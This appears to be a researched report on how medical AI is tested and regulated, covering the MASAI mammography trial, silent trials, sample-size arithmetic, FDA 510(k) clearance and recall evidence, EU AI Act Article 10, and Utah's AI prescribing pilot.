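Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported screening met that standard.

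Press coverage went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on a press release, says that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the data are also compatible with a 35% fall or an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. The headline's claim about aggressive cancers needs the same caution, since there were 43 with AI and 59 without it, a ratio of 0.73 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 1.08.

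Even with 100,000 women, the trial was barely large enough to show non-inferiority. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval for the ratio between them would have run from about 0.75 to 1.33, and the trial would have failed.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining 65 may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, cases of overdiagnosis, or partly due to chance. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would reduce the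 AI group's sensitivity to 76.9%. Results from the next screening round should help to explain the difference, because the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round if AI led to earlier detection.

The trial is strong evidence that these radiologists could safely do far fewer readings with this program. It is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers, and it did not measure deaths.

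### One country and one product

All the women lived in southwest Sweden, and radiologists at one centre in Malmö read the mammograms. The trial used one manufacturer's X-ray machines and one version of one AI program. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. A less experienced radiologist might trust a low score too readily or recall every woman with a high one.

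Swedish programmes also recall few women by international standards, so the effect on false alarms could differ elsewhere. Swedish clinics do not routinely collect data on race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not check whether the program worked equally well for different ethnic groups, although up to 35% of the target population has an immigrant background.

Public funders and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial, and nobody who wrote the 2025 paper declared a financial tie to ScreenPoint Medical. That removes one reason to doubt the results, but a hospital with other machines or another program would still need its own evidence.

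### The sequence of tests

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages, from development on past records to monitoring after release. The sequence below adds checks on the data. Most of them cost little enough to do first, and they can find problems such as wrong labels before anyone pays for a randomised trial.

| Step | Fault it can catch |
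|---|---|
| Fix the intended use: which patients, and which decision | A label that answers a different question, such as cost instead of need |
| Audit the labels and sources | Wrong labels, copied images, or ill and healthy people from different places |
| Lock the model, its threshold and its image processing | Scores raised by adjusting the model to the test set |
| Test at new sites | Dependence on one hospital's equipment, patients or habits |
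| Test subgroups | Poor results in some patients, hidden by a good average |
| Compare with the simplest existing method | A model that adds little to a few questions or a routine test |
| Check calibration | Risk estimates that are too high or too low |
| Run silently on live patients | Missing or altered inputs, late results and too many alarms |
| Run a prospective or randomised study | Clinicians who ignore the output, trust it too much, or act on it without benefit |
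| Release in stages and monitor | Rare harms, and changes in patients, equipment or software |

Google's mammography program illustrates several of these faults. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the program on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The program's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only the cancers that radiologists had found at the original screening. It was 54% when they also counted cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The 54% and 44% figures include some cancers that may not have been visible at the original screening. But the 91% figure excludes every cancer that the radiologists missed, so it gives little indication of whether the program could improve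 on their performance.

Testing at new sites also means testing on different equipment. The program would have recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older model of X-ray machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

The best comparison depends on what the model would replace. MASAI compared AI with the double reading that women would otherwise have received. The alternative to a COVID-19 cough test was a list of symptoms, so the UK researchers matched participants on symptoms and calculated expected utility.

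*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for each of 1,000 people, about 100 of them should turn out to be ill. If only 50 do, the model overstates the risk, even if it has an excellent AUC because it ranks people in the right order. Calibration matters whenever a doctor or patient acts on the predicted risk itself.

### How many patients a test needs

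The size of a test depends mainly on how many ill people it includes. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly this number of positive cases:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of patients have the disease, a study needs about 6,900 patients (138 ÷ 0.02) to find 138 cases. To reach the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients, it needs about 69,000, assuming the disease is equally common in that subgroup.

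| Aim | Positive cases | Patients at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 90%, within 5 points | 138 | 6,900 |
| The same, in a subgroup of one tenth | 138 in the subgroup | 69,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 12,300 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, within 2 points | 864 | 43,200 |

These are minimum figures. A study of exactly 6,900 patients has about an even chance of finding fewer than 138 cases, and a study needs about 7,700 patients for a 90% chance of finding at least 138. Studies also lose cases when an image is unusable or a patient cannot be followed up, and the formula assumes that the labels are correct.

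Specificity is much easier to estimate than sensitivity, because 98% of the patients are healthy. Comparing two methods is often harder than measuring one, because the difference between them may be smaller than the margin of error for either.

Sensitivity is hard to measure precisely when a disease is rare, even in a large trial. MASAI's control group had 52,872 women but only 355 cancers, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 68.9% to 78.3%, a margin of about 5 points. The British study was larger, but some of its subgroups were small. It included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, who would have had about 20 cancers at the study's overall rate. The program's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. Kelly and colleagues report no systematic disparities between demographic groups,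 which fairly describes the overall pattern, but the study included too few women of mixed ethnicity to provide much reassurance about that group.

A study can avoid most of the extra recruitment by recruiting members of the subgroup directly. 6,900 of them give the same precision for the subgroup as 69,000 patients of whom a tenth belong to it. Researchers can also save effort by selecting from stored cases, for example by taking every patient with the disease and a random sample of those without it. Both groups should come from the same hospitals and period, or the test will have the same fault as the early COVID-19 datasets.

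### Silent trials

Mass General Brigham's test of Epic's new sepsis model was a *silent trial*, in which a hospital runs a model on patients as they arrive but does not show the results to the people treating them. The patients are at little risk, and the model has to work with whatever data the hospital produces.

A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto uncovered a non-medical fault. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they had developed to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but fell to 0.50, the level of chance, on new patients, where it flagged every kidney.

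The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the training images were JPEG files, a format that discards some detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 for the images alone and to 0.85 with age and side included.

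The researchers had found this remedy by experimenting with data from the silent trial's patients, so they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial, in which it had an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. The label was whether a child eventually had surgery, so the model may have learned to predict surgeons' habits as well as the disease.

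Kelly and colleagues ran Google's program silently on 9,266 examinations at 12 London screening sites. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023 the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team raised the threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

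The AUC was 0.98 both on the stored mammograms and in the silent run. The program still ranked the women well, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. A hospital that relied on the AUC and skipped the silent run could have had two or three times as many recalls from the program as from a human reader.

Silent trials vary widely in practice. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' actual conditions. Without that check, a silent trial can show that the software runs but not that its outputs are correct. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some,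 wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians would respond to the model. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against treating a prospective study as evidence of benefit when the system only ran alongside care. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, and one who sees a mark may notice a tumour they would otherwise have missed. MASAI's design allowed for both effects, so only a study that showed radiologists the scores could measure the result.

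### After the trial

Randomised trials can mislead when taken together, even if each one is sound. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported positive results for their main outcome. According to Maru (2025), the findings of nearly 80% of completed studies of medical machine learning had not been disclosed within three years. If unsuccessful studies are more likely to stay unpublished, the 81% overstates how often AI helps. A hospital should therefore give more weight to a trial of the product it plans to buy than to the general success rate.

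Releasing a model at a few sites first limits the harm from any faults the trial missed. A screening service can find some of these within weeks by comparing the program's recall rate with its radiologists', as the London team did. Missed cancers take up to two years to appear, and a single service may have too few to notice a change. A service that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers at the rate in MASAI's control group, but chance alone could produce anything from about 10 to 26, so an increase of a third, to 24, would not stand out. Services therefore need to pool their results, ideally through a national cancer registry.

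*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of oversight after release, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting channels and rules for withdrawing a model. It found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire the models they use.

### Reporting guidelines and sound studies

Researchers have written several standards to make these tests easier to judge:

- The STANDING Together recommendations cover the data. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, set out 29 of them, on documenting a dataset's contents and limits and on checking for harm to particular groups.
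- TRIPOD+AI covers reports on developing or evaluating a prediction model, as *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* explains.
- STARD-AI covers reports on the accuracy of a diagnostic test that uses AI. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe it as a minimum set of criteria.
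- DECIDE-AI covers reports on early clinical use, including who uses the system, how it fits into their work and what safety problems arise.
- CONSORT-AI covers reports on randomised trials. It adds 14 items to the usual checklist, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, such as the software version and an analysis of its errors.
- PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested it, covering the participants, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis.

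A complete report can describe a bad study. A team could meet every requirement for describing its patients by stating clearly that its COVID-19 patients were adults and its comparison patients were small children, but its model would still be useless. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* says that researchers should not use STARD, the guideline on which STARD-AI is based, to appraise a study's quality. PROBAST+AI is meant for that purpose, but its users rely on the information in the report, so good reporting makes faults easier for them to find.

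### Are trials too slow for software?

The first woman joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. By then ScreenPoint Medical had been selling a newer version of Transpara for about a year. Developers can reasonably object that if every version needs a five-year trial, hospitals will always be using old software or software that nobody has tested in a trial. Delay can also harm patients, because if the MASAI result holds elsewhere, one or two of every 1,000 women screened without AI have a cancer that radiologists could have found sooner with it.

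The team spent much of that time waiting for interval cancers. It reached its planned safety check after 80,000 women, about 15 months into the trial, and published the result in 2023. The AI group's detection rate had to exceed 3 per 1,000 for the trial to continue, and it was 6.1. A health service could start a limited release on early results like these while researchers wait for the slower ones.

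A new version of an AI model does not always need a new trial of the same size. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the version used in MASAI (1.7) and a newer one (2.1) on 117,709 stored Norwegian examinations with known outcomes. The AUC for screen-detected and interval cancers combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers given that score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

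Those averages don't show how individual cancers were rescored. Among the 737 screen-detected cancers, 58 moved up into the top category and 11 dropped out of it. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up and 24 dropped out. Under MASAI's rules, a cancer that drops out of the top category gets one reader instead of two, so an update that is better overall can still make some patients worse off. The comparison also can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. Still, the comparison is a good reason to move on to a silent trial of the new version and, if that goes well, perhaps to skip a second trial of 100,000 women.

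Trials can also become faster. MASAI's image archive assigned women to groups automatically, and a screening programme could use the same method to compare old and new versions of a model during routine care. Because randomised trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials and careful reanalysis of past records to decide which models to test in a randomised trial.

The amount of new testing should depend on what has changed. A new threshold may need only a check on recent local patients, while a retrained model needs the stored-case comparison and a silent run. If the developer changes who reads the images, for example so that no radiologist reads low-risk cases, the MASAI results no longer cover that use and a new trial is justified.

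Hospitals don't have to install every update as soon as it appears. Many were still using Epic's original sepsis model seven years after its release, so there was plenty of time to run a trial.

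## What US and EU rules require before release

Neither US nor EU law requires a company to run a randomised trial like MASAI before it sells medical AI. In the United States, most products reach hospitals after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are similar to a product already on sale. Some algorithms, including the original Epic Sepsis Model, reached patients without FDA review.

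### Clearance by similarity

The main US route is *510(k) clearance*, which takes its name from a section of the law on medical devices. Suppose a company wants to sell a program that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays:

1. It picks a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market with the same intended use, such as a competitor's program.
2. It explains how its own program differs and argues that the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.
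3. It supplies test results. For image software, these often come from running the program on stored images with known answers.
4. If the FDA agrees that the program is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, the company can sell it.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the 510(k) route does not require prospective tests on people. Two other routes have stricter requirements. *De Novo* classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and *premarket approval* is for high-risk devices, whose makers must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness.

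Few AI products take either of those routes. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the FDA's public list as of October 2026. Of the list's 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k) and 1,230 (76.2%) were in radiology. The FDA added a record 335 entries for 2025, compared with 18 for 2016.

Each entry is one authorisation, so a new version of a product can have its own entry. Merging the versions leaves 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, and their users may not know the AI is there. The FDA says the list is incomplete.

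A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one. According to Alshahrani, 22 of the 40 De Novo decisions created product categories that later received 181 clearances through 510(k). Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that about a third of AI devices cleared through 510(k) trace back to predicates without AI. They warn that small risks could build up over several generations. If each of five successive programs were 3 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%. The FDA can prevent this by holding every product to a fixed target. The clearance studies do not compare successive products, so they cannot show whether such a decline has happened.

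### What companies disclose about their tests

For *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) read the FDA's public documents on all 903 AI-enabled devices listed by August 2024. For 218 devices, the documents said that nobody had done a clinical performance study, and for another 180 they did not say either way. The rest reported one, though usually with little detail:

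| Reported in public documents | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| Retrospective study | 193 | 21.4% |
| Prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 4.5% |
| Randomised study | 12 | 1.3% |
| Study of unstated design | 259 | 28.7% |
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 | 16.1% |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 | 13.0% |

The paper's figures for prospective and randomised studies, 8.1% and 2.4%, are higher because they are shares of the 505 devices with a clinical study.

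The tests also tend to be small. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Only 323 of their summaries gave a sample size, and the median was 300. If a tenth of 300 patients have the disease, the company has 30 cases for measuring sensitivity. A program that finds 27 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

Only 31 of those 691 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the people tested. Reporting has since improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 77 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (45.8%) reported sex, race or ethnicity. Most of those reported sex, and only 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity. The two studies defined demographic reporting differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Lin and colleagues also found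 a rise in bias assessment within their own sample, from 2.5% of the devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared later.

Almost no company reports whether its device improved patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

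I would treat that figure of three as a minimum. The team found trials by following registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that began after clearance. An automated search of published papers could have caught some of these, but only if the papers used the device's name and the expected terms. Many products also have a modest purpose, such as sharpening a scan, and a trial measuring deaths would make little sense for them.

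The public summaries are also shorter than the files that companies send to the FDA. The agency said in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that its review of listed devices includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity". Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight. But a hospital has access only to the summary, and if that does not describe the patients studied, the hospital cannot tell whether they resembled its own.

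### Do untested devices get recalled more often?

Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices had been recalled, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

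The team adjusted for the type of company, the clinical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for whether the product included hardware. This matters because hardware can fail in ways that software cannot. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include problems that testing the algorithm on more patients would not have prevented: a weak battery, a probe handle that might crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

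A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), did account for hardware. It found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. The gap between devices with and without a clinical study became much smaller once the model included hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology machine with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

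The paper still concludes that missing study information is associated with a higher risk of recall. It estimates the risk at 1.39 times as high, with a 95% range from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The researchers counted an effect as real if it had an 80% probability of being in the stated direction, which is a lenient standard.

Recalls are a poor way to detect the faults described in this report. A company recalls a scanner when somebody notices that it has mixed up two patients' images. But users are unlikely to notice that a pneumothorax detector does worse on patients without chest drains unless they test for it, so a program with that fault could stay on sale for years without a recall.

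### The FDA's draft guidance on data

On 7 January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what companies should submit. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists data quality, bias and transparency among the draft's main concerns. Under the draft, companies should describe where their data came from, how they established the reference standard and how they kept the test data separate from the training data. They should also show that the data represent the product's intended patients, and report results for relevant subgroups.

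In the draft, the FDA also asks companies to use the word "validation" only in its legal sense, as Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* notes. In device law, the word means evidence that a finished product meets its users' needs. Machine learning researchers also use it for the data with which they choose between versions of a model, so a reader could mistake a score from model selection for the result of a final test.

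These requests would have exposed some of the faults described in earlier sections. Once a developer listed its image sources, reviewers would have reason to suspect a COVID-19 detector whose positive and negative images came from different collections. The chest drain problem would be harder to catch, because companies report results for the subgroups they think of, and few would have thought to separate patients with drains.

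The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA had put finishing it on the lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even in final form, FDA guidance is advice, and a company may use another method if it can persuade the agency. MedTech Dive therefore overstates the document's force when it writes that all AI algorithms "are required" to be trained on data that reflect the intended patients. In practice, most companies will follow the guidance because the FDA decides whether they can sell their product.

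### Software that escapes device review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
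- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps nearly all radiology AI under FDA review, which helps explain radiology's share of the list. The last condition is harder to apply. A doctor can check a drug interaction warning by looking up the two drugs, but a sepsis score built from dozens of weighted inputs is much harder to check at the bedside, and a nurse who has to respond within minutes may not try.

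In 2022 the FDA advised that software warning of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model without clearance. The agency authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite Epic's model among the failures that show the risk of weak evidence after clearance, but it better illustrates the risk of having no review.

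In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support software. It said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The Cures Act also exempts administrative software for health care facilities. Its examples include "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which nearly describes the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Congress had reason to exclude billing and budgeting tools, since they do not diagnose anyone. But the exemption depends on the seller's stated purpose for the software, and the algorithm caused harm because hospitals used it to choose patients for extra care.

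Insurers' tools for approving or refusing treatment usually fall outside device law too, because insurers use them to decide what to pay for, not to diagnose patients. Medicare requires its private insurers to consider each patient's circumstances before refusing care, so they may not rely only on an algorithm's average. That rule covers the insurer's decision, but nobody has to test the software's accuracy before an insurer uses it.

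A separate set of federal rules covers algorithms inside electronic health records. In December 2023, the US health department's technology office completed a rule requiring developers of certified record systems to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. These include who was in the training data, how well they represent the intended patients, and the results of any external validation. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, and developers have to give the information to customers but not to the public. Under this rule, Epic would have had to tell hospitals that its original model was trained using billing codes.

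In December 2025 the same office proposed deleting these requirements as part of a wider deregulation programme. Hospitals that wanted the information would then have to ask for it in their contracts, and small hospitals have little power to insist.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires that the training, validation and test data for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Developers must also account for the place and setting in which people will use the system.

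The article sets out what developers have to examine, including:

- how they collected the data and where the data came from
- how they labelled, cleaned and updated the data
- what they assume the data measure
- whether they have enough suitable data
- which biases could affect people's health, safety or rights, and how to reduce them
- which gaps remain.

Under the requirement about assumptions, a developer of the cost algorithm would have to state that it was using spending to stand for illness. An assessor could then ask whether the relationship between the two differs between groups. However, Article 10 does not define "sufficiently" representative or set a limit on wrong labels. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and delays in writing them were one of the European Commission's main reasons for postponing the rules.

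For medical devices, Article 10 adds to existing law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence, although not necessarily a randomised trial. It also places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a risk class that needs approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs a notified body's approval. The notified body then checks the device against both laws in one assessment, and the company can keep one set of technical documents.

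The EU's high-risk AI rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to a separate list of sensitive uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency and setting prices for health insurance. Some health software will therefore have to comply with Article 10 eight months before an X-ray program does.

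Products already on sale when the rules begin will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would no longer apply directly. This change could take effect before the rules begin to apply to those devices.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the European rules work. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no public list of AI-enabled medical devices like the FDA's, so nobody can yet check for missing evidence there as the American studies did.

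### What 100 patients can show in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a state-approved pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

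This is a staged release, and its value depends on how likely each stage is to reveal a fault. If a share *r* of prescriptions is wrong and doctors recognise every mistake, the chance of seeing at least one among *n* patients is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
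| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

The first 100 patients will therefore almost certainly reveal a gross fault, such as an AI that often ignores allergies. If the doctors find no mistakes, they can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 3%, which could still mean as many as 300 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. With 500 patients and no mistakes, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

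Small groups get much less protection. Doctors usually advise against retinoid creams, a common acne treatment, during pregnancy. If three of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI treated all three correctly, its true error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 63%. The company could learn more by testing the AI on several hundred invented cases of pregnant patients before it treats any real ones.

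The calculation also assumes doctors are good at spotting errors, but a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may accept it too readily. If the AI made errors for 1% of patients and doctors noticed only half of those errors, they would have a 39% chance of catching at least one in the first 100 patients. Some problems will not be visible in the prescription, such as a skin reaction that may take weeks to appear and that the patient may not report.

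This amount of caution seems reasonable for acne creams. Most mistakes would cause irritation or leave spots untreated, and the doctor's approval protects patients while the AI's error rate is least certain. The same numbers would be far too small for a program that decides which chest X-rays a radiologist doesn't need to see, because at a prevalence of 2%, only about two in 100 patients would have the disease.

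### Arguments over how strict the rules should be

The FDA now has to decide how to treat *generative AI*, which writes text or produces images instead of choosing from fixed answers. In August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper ranks products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Utah's AI acts very independently but could do little harm, while a program that marks possible tumours for a radiologist acts less independently but could do much more harm.

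Businesses worry mainly about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking products this way, but warns that badly judged rules could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The MASAI results suggest that delay can harm patients too, and full trials would be excessive for many of the products on the FDA's list.

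The FDA accommodates companies that update their software often by approving a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. In the plan, the company describes future updates and how it will test them. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 that the study of demographic reporting covered, 28 had such a plan. In April 2026, however, the agency rejected a petition for a partial 510(k) exemption for certain software, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA*.

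Hospitals that build their own models may lack the staff and money for a commercial application. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* says he opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

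Critics reply that the present system rewards companies for not gathering evidence. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors value a start-up largely by whether it has clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared product without proof that it helps patients. A company that pays for a large trial therefore risks a bad result, while a competitor can sell a product that was cleared because it resembles an existing one. The critics also compare this software with new drugs, which usually need large trials. That comparison is much more convincing for software that acts alone or replaces a human reader than for software that a radiologist can overrule.

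Requiring long trials could delay a product's release, but requiring disclosure would hardly delay it. A company already knows how many patients it tested its product on, at which hospitals, and who labeled the data. Publishing these facts in every clearance summary would take days and would let hospitals rule out products that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

For products that need stronger evidence, Lee and colleagues suggest either prospective testing before clearance or a temporary clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would suit breast screening, where early safety results arrive years before the final ones. It would need to last about five years to cover a trial as long as MASAI, and the FDA would have to be willing to withdraw a product that hospitals depended on.
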